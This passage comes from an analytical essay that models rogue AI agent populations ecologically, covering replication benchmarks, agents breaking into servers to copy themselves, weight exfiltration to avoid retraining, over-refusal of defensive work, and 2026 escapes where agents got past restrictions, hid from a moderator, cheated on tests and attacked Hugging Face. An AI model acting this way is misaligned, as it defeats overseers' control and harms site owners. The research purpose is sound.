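| Finding agents and shutting them down sooner | Lowers *L* |
| Freezing their payments or refusing to hire them | Lowers *s* |
| Checking the identity of people who rent computers, and patching servers that agents could steal | Raises *C* |

Several defences that are each too weak to bring *R* below 1 can do so together, because the terms multiply. Starting from a 30-day life, cutting *L* to 20 days leaves *R* at 1.6, cutting *s* to $3 leaves it at 1.8, and raising *C* to $75 leaves it at 1.6. All three changes together reduce it to 0.8.

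The formula slightly overestimates how many successors an agent leaves, because it assumes agents can buy fractions of a copy. In practice an agent might have to save the full $50 first, and it would lose its savings if somebody shut it down before then. If the risk of shutdown is the same every day, a 30-day average life then gives 1.9 successors instead of 2.4, and the break-even life rises to 18 days. Agents could avoid this by pooling their money in a shared account, but then one bank could stop them all. A lone founder has nobody to pool with, which creates a mild Allee effect.

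### Testing the steps one at a time

In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a threat it called "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises this threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. In the formula, acquiring resources means a high *s* or a low *C*, and evading shutdown means a high *L*. Most experiments since METR's description have tested whether agents can copy themselves at all.

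RepliBench, a benchmark from 2025, divides replication into getting a model's weights, getting computers, installing the model on them, and keeping access to them. Its 20 groups of tasks include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best on simplified versions of the early steps (getting money and computers) and struggled to install themselves and keep access.

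An agent that scores well on separate tasks can have a much lower chance of completing all of them. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to stay undetected throughout.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups, but it got ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. Under that scoring, a model that completes a task 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing it. Allowing ten attempts is fair if a failure has no consequences, but not if it alerts a defender.

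In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole sequence. They gave each of 32 AI systems access to a second computer, told it to replicate itself, and left it to work out how. To succeed, a system had to produce a separate running copy that answered requests and didn't depend on the original. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters.

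The researchers provided the computer and nobody tried to remove the copies, so the experiment didn't measure what it would take for an agent to obtain a computer or how long a copy would last. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that also requires the copy to persist and work in different computing environments, reports significant obstacles. Models had trouble retaining context and making decisions when several agents were involved.

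### Copying by breaking in

Air and colleagues made agents obtain the second computer themselves. Each agent received the address of a server running a deliberately vulnerable web application. It had to find the flaw, gain control of the server, and install a working language model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

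| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

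The Claude models differed in what they could do after breaking into the server. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but moved the weights across in only eight and got a copy running in two. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of its 37 compliant runs and got six copies running. Installing the model was the weak point, as on RepliBench, but Opus 4.6 had largely overcome it nine months after Opus 4 came out.

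Success rates should exclude refusals when they measure ability, but include them when they measure replacement, because an agent that refuses leaves no successor. GPT-5.4's success rate was 33% excluding refusals, but it produced only 12 copies in all 82 runs, or 15%. Replacement also depends on how capable the copies are. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but the Qwen3.5-122B model it left behind succeeds 19% of the time, so its lineage would lose most of its ability in one generation.

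The experiment also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B agents started from the first copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs. Agents at the next step succeeded in 6 of 421 runs and refused in 327.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India without human help. Making all three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The demonstration was a single chain, the researchers had prepared every target server, and they stopped the chain after the third copy.

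For an agent that steals its computers, the price of a copy matters less than how often it finds a suitable target. If it finds *f* suitable servers a day and turns each into a working copy with probability *p*, then

***R* = *fpL***

Qwen3.6-27B produced 16 copies in 59 runs, so *p* was about 0.27. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the copies lasted that long, each agent would need to find one suitable server every 2.7 days to replace itself. If it found only one a month, it would produce an average of 0.09 copies (*R* = 0.09).

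Both values are probably too favorable to the agents. The test servers had a single simple flaw and no firewalls or intrusion detection, and owners might notice a large model running on their machine sooner than they would notice an ordinary intruder. If *p* were 0.01, an agent would need to find ten servers a day. Only a small share of internet servers have graphics processors that can run these models. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step.

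### Copying without being told to

An agent that can copy itself doesn't add to a population unless it tries to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 21 models run an online service on a group of servers. The instructions didn't mention replication, but the agents could start more copies of themselves when demand rose. More than half the models showed a strong tendency to start more copies than they needed.

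Agents that were equally able to copy themselves did not show equal restraint. In one task, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. Qwen started more copies than necessary every time, 66 in total, while Claude never did and started 20. But Claude disobeyed when Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use any of the servers' resources, again copying itself in all ten trials. The same ban reduced the number of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself from nine to two.

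These copies were easy to make because the agent only had to type a standard command, which the software managing the servers carried out. They were also easy to remove because they ran on machines that the operator controlled. The results therefore show how agents use permission they already have, but provide little evidence about whether they would seek new machines without permission.

Agents have tried to leave in other tests. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by late 2025. That result covers only the models and situations it tested.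 People can also start a population on purpose, in which case the agents' own tendencies matter less.

### What developers now assess

Anthropic and OpenAI used to treat autonomous replication as a warning sign that could trigger stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

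Developers still consider the danger as part of broader assessments. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview treats "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one pathway to harm and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company as another. These are different habitats because the developer can switch off only the computers inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concentrates on the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work.

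In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card also describes the two models as Anthropic's strongest released models for cyber tasks. They would probably do better than Opus 4.6 on the replication test. But the overall risk rating combines ability, inclination and safeguards, so it can't be used to estimate a birth rate or a death rate.

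### Earnings, costs and competitors

An agent that rents its computers has to earn more than they cost. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, for a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.5-122B needs two processors of a more powerful type, which together cost $120 to $192 a day.

Whether agents can earn that much has become a more serious question in the past year. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

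A moderate rise in the success rate can greatly increase *R*, because an agent keeps only what remains after its running costs. Suppose an agent does one $40 job a day, gets paid only if the work is good enough, and costs $8 a day to run. A new copy costs $50, as before.

| Success rate | Net earnings per day | Break-even life |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$7.00 | None: it loses money |
| 21% | $0.40 | 125 days |
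| 41.3% | $8.52 | 6 days |

Doubling the success rate cuts the break-even life from four months to less than a week. The result is just as sensitive to the running cost. At $24 a day, even the agent with a 41.3% success rate would lose money unless it found more or better-paid work.

The index doesn't measure income, either. Agents in the index are given their projects, while a freelancer has to find clients, pass identity checks and receive payment. An escaped agent also couldn't simply take Claude Fable 5.2 along, since the model's weights aren't public. It could pay the developer for access, but the developer could close the account. For an agent that wants its own copy of a model, the relevant earnings are those of open-weight models, which the UK AI Security Institute placed four to eight months behind the leading closed models in 2025.

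Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the agent's running cost fell that much, from $8 to 62 cents a day, and nothing else changed, even an agent with a 2.5% success rate would make a profit of about 38 cents a day. A smaller model of equal ability would also fit on more computers, which would enlarge the agent's habitat.

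However, lawful businesses can buy the same cheap AI, and competition among them should lower the price of the jobs. If the price of a job, the running cost and the cost of a new copy all fell 13-fold, *s* and *C* would fall by the same proportion and *R* wouldn't change. Cheaper AI helps the population only if the agents' costs fall faster than their income. This competition would affect income from fraud less.

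A security team that uses AI to look for intruders could also do 13 times as much checking on the same budget, which would shorten *L*. Some of the agents' costs may hardly fall, such as the cost of getting past an identity check that requires a person to appear.

### Copies that change

A population that fails to replace itself could still recover if better variants appeared in time, as Müller and colleagues expect of evolving AI. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways a model might reproduce. The least demanding method, copying the file of weights, doesn't allow evolution because every copy is identical.

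Hintze then let tiny models, with about 10,000 weights each, make small random changes to their weights whenever they copied themselves. The models carried a controller for a simple block-catching game, and those that played better left more offspring. Average scores rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve others survived because they had damaged the line of code that made the changes, so they copied themselves exactly from then on.

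A model can also train a child from scratch on text it writes. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest practical language models. Making one child took two days on a rented processor, which cost $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. On standard tests, the child beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. With *s* at $4 a day, a parent would need 25 to 50 days to pay for a child that could probably earn much less than the parent.

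These results suggest that today's large models are unlikely to evolve through changes to their weights. They don't rule out evolution through an agent's instructions and memories, which it can rewrite using very little compute and without changing its weights.

### Personalities that move between models

In 2026 people who work on AI safety began to discuss agents whose identity consists mostly of instructions and memories, stored as text, that any sufficiently capable model can act out. Such an agent can reproduce by getting its text into another agent's instructions or memory, without moving a large file of weights. Air and colleagues recount that Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a simpler version in 2024, a prompt that spread between AI applications when those applications retrieved stored text containing it.

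Copying a personality costs very little, so *C* is close to zero and money no longer limits *R*. Instead, *R* depends on how many agents each adopter contacts, what share of them adopt the personality, and how long they keep it. If each adopter contacts 20 other agents a day, 1% of them adopt the personality, and each keeps it for four days on average, then *R* is 20 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.8. If they keep it for six days, *R* is 1.2.

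The population is vulnerable because the model it runs on usually belongs to somebody else. If only a few companies offer models good enough to sustain the personality, they can refuse to run it, and a filter that detects its text could remove most of the population at once. A personality that could move between providers, or fall back on an open-weight model, would be harder to stop, especially once many different versions existed. For now, providers have considerable power because open-weight models perform worse on long tasks.

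People disagree about how much evolution adds to this danger. Variation might produce a version of a personality that providers fail to detect, but most changes could just as easily make it worse at spreading, and many lineages of organisms have gone extinct even though they could evolve. Personalities might also become less important once models can reliably copy their own weights to outside machines, because an agent that does so is harder to shut down than one that depends on a provider. However, a personality that depends on a provider could still run on machines too small to hold a whole model.

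### When a minority converts the rest

The calculation for personalities assumes that each contact has the same chance of success no matter how many agents have already converted. That may not hold for agents that try to fit in with one another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied such agents with a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of two letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few games.

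The researchers started with groups of 24 or 48 agents that had all settled on one letter. They then added committed agents that always chose the other letter, and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that could switch the whole group to that letter.

The share of committed agents needed to convert a group from one letter to the other ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. After a few rounds, the models tended to favour one letter, even when they had shown no preference at the start. A small minority could convert a group to the favoured letter, far fewer agents than it took to convert a group away from it. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

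The threshold resembles a strong Allee effect, since a small group of newcomers fails where a larger one takes over. But the committed agents in the naming game never change their letter, so below the threshold they don't die out, and the group settles into a mixture of both letters. A deviant minority that nobody removes could likewise persist for a long time without spreading, then convert the group when a few more arrive.

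The second difference is that this threshold is a share of the group. In the model by Wittmann and colleagues, 50 founders are enough to expect growth. With a 25% threshold, two agents could convert a group of eight, but a well-mixed group of a million would need 250,000. This kind of recruitment should therefore be easiest in small teams of agents that mostly talk to each other. Adding many ordinary agents to a team would raise the number of recruiters needed. Dividing a large network into small closed teams would make each team easier to convert, but it would also slow the spread between them.

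Adopting a letter is much easier than adopting a plan to evade an operator. The agents had no instructions that favoured the old letter, nothing to lose except points, and a direct reward for agreeing with their partner. Deployed agents have instructions from their operators and often gain nothing by imitating each other. If a model's training strongly favours staying within its limits, breaking those limits would be like the less favoured letter and would need a larger minority to spread. Ashery and colleagues also found that they couldn't predict the favoured letter by testing agents individually, so a safety test of a single agent might not reveal which behaviour a group would settle on.

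### Which measurements would settle it

The missing evidence is mainly about losses, because most experiments made no attempt to remove the copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the agent's running services to reclaim resources. A fuller test would run for several generations of agents in a closed network with limited computers, realistic prices and a security team.

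The most useful result would be the number of lasting successors each agent leaves before it is shut down. To tell replacements from new arrivals, researchers would need to record which agent started or recruited each new one. They should also record how each one was added, because blocking the use of stolen computers may not stop recruitment. Recruits should count as successors only if they keep acting outside their limits after contact with the recruiter ends.

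Researchers would have to follow each starting group until every member had stopped. Averaging only the agents that had already been shut down would leave out the longest-lived ones and underestimate both *L* and *R*. If the agents' fates were independent and the true *R* was close to one, following 200 agents would be enough to estimate *R* to within about 0.2. Agents that shared passwords or providers would not have independent fates, which would make the estimate less accurate, so researchers should repeat the whole trial as well as adding agents to it.

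Outside the laboratory, cloud providers and payment companies could report some of the same numbers, such as how long deviant agents ran before anyone noticed, how much money passed through the agents' accounts, and how many agents reappeared after a shutdown. These reports would omit agents that were never detected, but providers could estimate how many they miss by releasing harmless test agents and counting how many their own staff find.

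Finally, researchers should start the closed trials with groups of different sizes, as Crawley and Tanaka recommend, because *R* could be below one in a small group and above one in a larger group.

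## What the agent escapes of 2026 show

The agent escapes of 2026 show more about how escaped agents are lost than laboratory tests of replication do, because they happened on real websites and company networks, and some of the owners fought back. Each escape was an introduction in the ecological sense, because agents began to act somewhere their developer had not meant them to. In each case the agents later disappeared. The two largest escapes involved OpenAI's agents.

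### A month on a German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. People had edited it only 20 times in the decade before AI agents began writing on it on 24 May 2026. The agents left about 18,000 posts, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, an investigation by researchers working with the nonprofit Nightingale Collective. The agents were apparently doing timed tasks for OpenAI that required them to look things up on the web. OpenAI wanted the agents to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way around that restriction. They then used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around other restrictions.

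The posts carried 3,700 different names that the agents had chosen for themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The number of agents may differ, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. But each name had only about five posts on average, which suggests many brief visitors rather than a few persistent ones. The agents' tasks also seem to have been short. In one example, an agent had about 16 minutes for the first question and 43 minutes to prepare for the next, and most tasks had five questions. If the other intervals were similar, a run lasted a few hours, so more than 100 runs could have followed one another in a month.

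According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a moderator began cleaning up the wiki on 2 June, but activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. OpenAI IP addresses first appeared among the wiki's visitors on 21 June. The agents stopped posting on 22 June, after posting on 26 of the previous 30 days, and returned only on 1 and 2 July.

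The public learned of this on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the outside researchers found the posts in late August, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks by then. The moderator had been deleting pages since early June, so SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* goes too far in describing the activity as unnoticed for three months. However, the moderator may not have known what was writing the pages.

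Other researchers then searched the web for the names and phrases that the agents had used. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) cites six groups of investigators who had found more than ten other sites. Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that agents made almost 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki between May and July and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Most of the finds consisted of only a few posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* notes that volunteers had not confirmed many of the finds or traced most of the new sites to a company.

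The other sites make it harder to interpret the sudden silence on DseWiki. The researchers told Nolan that they had found signs of agent activity before and after the period their first report covered. Some agents may therefore have used other sites after DseWiki went quiet.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A separate group of OpenAI agents had been leaving each other messages on one of the company's servers since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. OpenAI says its responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline the next day, fixed the flaw they had used, and switched to a fresh installation, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had built another message board.

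OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate what happened next. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to work from. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests. Some had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

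Most of the attack's approximately 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* rose from 3,779 on 9 July to a peak of 7,677 on 11 July, then fell to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity inside its own network until 19 July, and began to contain it the next day.

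### Isolated actions by Claude

Anthropic's agents escaped in much smaller numbers. Some of its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four such incidents, one of which spanned four runs. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single Claude agent. None of the agents tried to coordinate with others or hide evidence, and some tried to stop the task.

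In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less serious cases. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw and reached data that a website had restricted. In another, it sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic judged the impact minimal. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

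| Escape | Agents and arrivals | Copying or recruitment | Opposition | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 3,700 names; number of agents unknown; new posts on most days | No copying reported; recruitment unknown | One moderator, later probably OpenAI | 24 May to 22 June, then 1–2 July | Probably OpenAI; not confirmed |
| Other sites | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly unknown | May to July on one wiki; otherwise mostly unknown | Unknown |
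| Hugging Face | About 700, from several batches of launches | No copying reported; recruitment through a message board | Hugging Face's security team | 9 to 13 July | Mass stop of unknown cause, then a lockout |
| Claude in cybersecurity tests | One agent in each of four incidents | No coordination; no copying reported | Unknown | Unknown | Some agents tried to stop; otherwise unknown |
| Claude on real websites | Isolated actions | None reported | Restrictions on the sites and on Claude's tools | No lasting population reported | Anthropic later cut web access in its evaluations |

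### New launches or recruits

None of the published accounts of these escapes describes an agent copying itself, so a birth rate above zero would have to come from recruitment. The best place to look for recruitment is the message board from before the Hugging Face attack. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted there. After six hours the number had reached 76, far below the roughly 2,800 (53 × 53) it would have reached if it had kept growing at the same rate.

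The population grew again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The early slowdown may mean that most of the running agents likely to join had already joined. Either way, the population's size depended heavily on how many agents OpenAI launched.

The board did draw agents into more serious misconduct. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. But many had found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so this is weak evidence on whether deviant agents can convert well-behaved ones. If "tens of thousands" of launches means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents joined the board.

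Agents also started message boards repeatedly. In the July tests, they had started a different board five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main board didn't know about the earlier one. With so many attempts, it hardly mattered whether any one founder survived. Erasing the board on 6 July removed one population without changing the conditions that had produced it.

That return came from new agents that OpenAI launched, which found another way to communicate. The earlier agents didn't recover, so this isn't a case of recovering from a fix without human help, which no computer worm has managed.

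Later agents may nevertheless have inherited a tendency to look for message boards. If training rewarded agents for answers they got from a board, it could have produced this tendency. OpenAI notes that the July agents were trained while agents were using the earlier board. Willison suggests that training may likewise have taught agents to look for DseWiki, although nobody has confirmed this. Boudry would still call such agents domesticated, because OpenAI controls their reproduction. But OpenAI would be breeding a trait it didn't want, and deleting the messages would not remove the trait.

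Information also outlasted the agents that gathered it. The founder of the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single long-running agent could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Such cooperation could produce an Allee effect.

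Steady arrivals therefore mattered more than the persistence of any one agent, but later arrivals had more to work with.

### Fewer enemies or more

Almost nobody used DseWiki, but the agents had one enemy there, the moderator, who was already deleting pages two weeks before their busiest period. On 19 June one agent noticed that the deletions were proceeding in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The volume of edits also protected the agents. They made an average of 77 an hour, day and night, for a week, which is hard for a volunteer to keep up with.

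Neglect alone wasn't enough to attract a large population. The chemistry wiki received only about 30 edits in roughly the same months. The known cases are also a biased sample, because on a busy site people would probably delete strange posts quickly and the agents might move on, leaving little for researchers to find. DseWiki, by contrast, stored every edit longer than 64 characters, including those on most of the pages the moderator had deleted. To test whether neglect helped, researchers would need a list of all the sites the agents tried, including those where they failed.

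OpenAI, which could end the agents' runs, was probably what finally stopped them on DseWiki. In ecological terms, it was an enemy they had brought with them. The agents fell silent the day after OpenAI's first visits, which is strong evidence, but OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed that it intervened, and an intervention on 22 June would not explain the posts on 1 and 2 July.

The agents met more effective enemies at Hugging Face than at OpenAI. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face shut the agents out four days after the attack began and six days before OpenAI detected anything suspicious. Hugging Face's defence may have been weaker at first because the attack peaked on a Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one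 reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's response partly supports Boudry's prediction that domesticated AI would help people fight feral AI. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI helped it detect the intrusion and then analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but they blocked much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Safeguards that keep a model from helping attackers can therefore also make it less useful against escaped agents.

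The two cases don't support a general rule that escaped agents leave their enemies behind. An agent may meet little resistance when it posts on a forgotten wiki, but if it needs something valuable from a company, it has to get past people paid to protect it. The least defended places may also be the least useful to an agent. DseWiki, for example, provided somewhere to write but no computers that could run a large model.

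### Dependence on the developer

About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure. The other 1.5%, about 250 edits, don't show that any agents had moved elsewhere, because an edit's address shows the route the message took, not where the model ran, and some agents sent their traffic through other services.

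The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained control of an outside computer, which another company's customer was renting, and used it as a base. They kept that base until 13 July, but the coordinators disappeared when their runs ended on 12 July. The computer could carry out the agents' commands, but evidently it didn't keep them running.

These agents' models stayed on computers that OpenAI supplied, so the agents never lost something they depended on, as a plant does when it is cut off from its pollinators. The escapes therefore provide almost no evidence about agents that carry their own weights and pay for their own computers.

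### Were these sink populations?

OpenAI's launches supplied both the members of the Hugging Face population and the agents it could recruit. The population was therefore almost certainly a sink, in the practical sense that it could not have outlasted the launches. The same is probably true of DseWiki. Recruitment might still have been fast while a batch was running, just as an infection can spread quickly through a hospital ward and end when the ward closes.

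The sudden endings don't show how close the agents were to replacing themselves. Suppose 500 agents run for five hours on average, and launches stop. If they recruit nobody, about four are left after a day. If each recruits an average of 0.9 others from a large pool, about 310 are left after a day, and it takes almost two weeks for the number to fall to one. The silence on DseWiki fits the faster decline. But OpenAI may have stopped every run at once, which would have ended the population just as suddenly even if each agent had been recruiting two others.

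To measure replacement, OpenAI would have had to stop launching agents and leave the existing ones alone, which would have been reckless on the open internet.

### Reassurance and alarm

The record can be read as reassuring, because no escape with a known outcome ended in a takeover. Most of the attackers' actions failed, and there is no sign that any population survived the loss of its developer's computers. Anthropic's incidents also seem extremely rare, with four in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million.

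That rate depends on what one counts, as it did for the birds imported to Taiwan. Claude may have had no opportunity to break into anything in many of the 481 million transcripts. An earlier Anthropic review covered about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and four incidents in that many runs would be a rate of about one in 35,000. Including the less serious actions that Anthropic disclosed in October would raise the rate further.

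Import AI (2026) suggests that "maybe agent escapes are the new normal", because more capable agents will increasingly find ways to communicate. The late discovery of two incidents supports this concern. Outsiders found the DseWiki posts about two months after the agents had stopped, and OpenAI noticed the July activity only after Hugging Face had ended the attack. A more harmful population could have used those delays to do more damage.

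The known cases were also easy to find. About half the names on DseWiki suggested a connection with OpenAI, and the site kept most of the posts. Agents that used ordinary names on a site that deletes old messages might have left no trace. The missing cases probably include many agents that failed quickly, as with unrecorded insect introductions, but they could also include the most successful ones, if those survived by avoiding attention.

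Even with perfect records, there would be too few cases to show that establishment is very unlikely. If ten independent escapes had all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for 1,000 failed introductions. Many of the actual escapes shared a developer, a model or a testing partner, so they were not independent.

The reassuring reading is stronger for agents that depend on their developer's computers, because the developer can end their runs. But the developer won't act on an escape it hasn't noticed or has decided to ignore, so the alarming reading is stronger on detection. For independent agents, neither reading has much support.

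### Records that would decide between them

Developers already hold much of the missing evidence. Four kinds of record would be especially useful:

- **Launches and endings.** The start and end of each run, set against activity on the message boards, would show whether the population ever grew while launches were falling. It would also help to explain the sudden stops on 22 June and 12 July.
- **First contact.** Transcripts can show whether an agent broke its limits before or after it read another agent's message. Only agents that changed their behaviour because of the message should count as recruits.
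- **Movements of weights.** Network and account records could show whether any agent tried to copy a model to an outside computer, and whether a copy ran there.
- **Searches that found nothing.** A developer could publish how many runs it searched, what it searched for, and how many deliberately planted cases the search caught. A report of no escapes would then be much more informative.

The most valuable period to examine may be 13 to 20 July. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July, but agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, after the coordinators had gone. If other agents took over the coordinators' work and the population recovered, investigators should be able to tell from the logs whether OpenAI's new launches were responsible.

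To estimate how many sites they have missed, outside researchers could adapt a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 sites, another finds 14, and seven are on both lists. The second team found seven of the first team's 12, so if the searches were independent, it probably found about the same share of all the sites. The estimated total is then 12 × 14 / 7 = 24, and the teams have found 19 of them. The real searches shared data and looked for similar phrases, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

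Such evidence currently depends mostly on what companies choose to release. The head of an AI watchdog told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki but would not say when.
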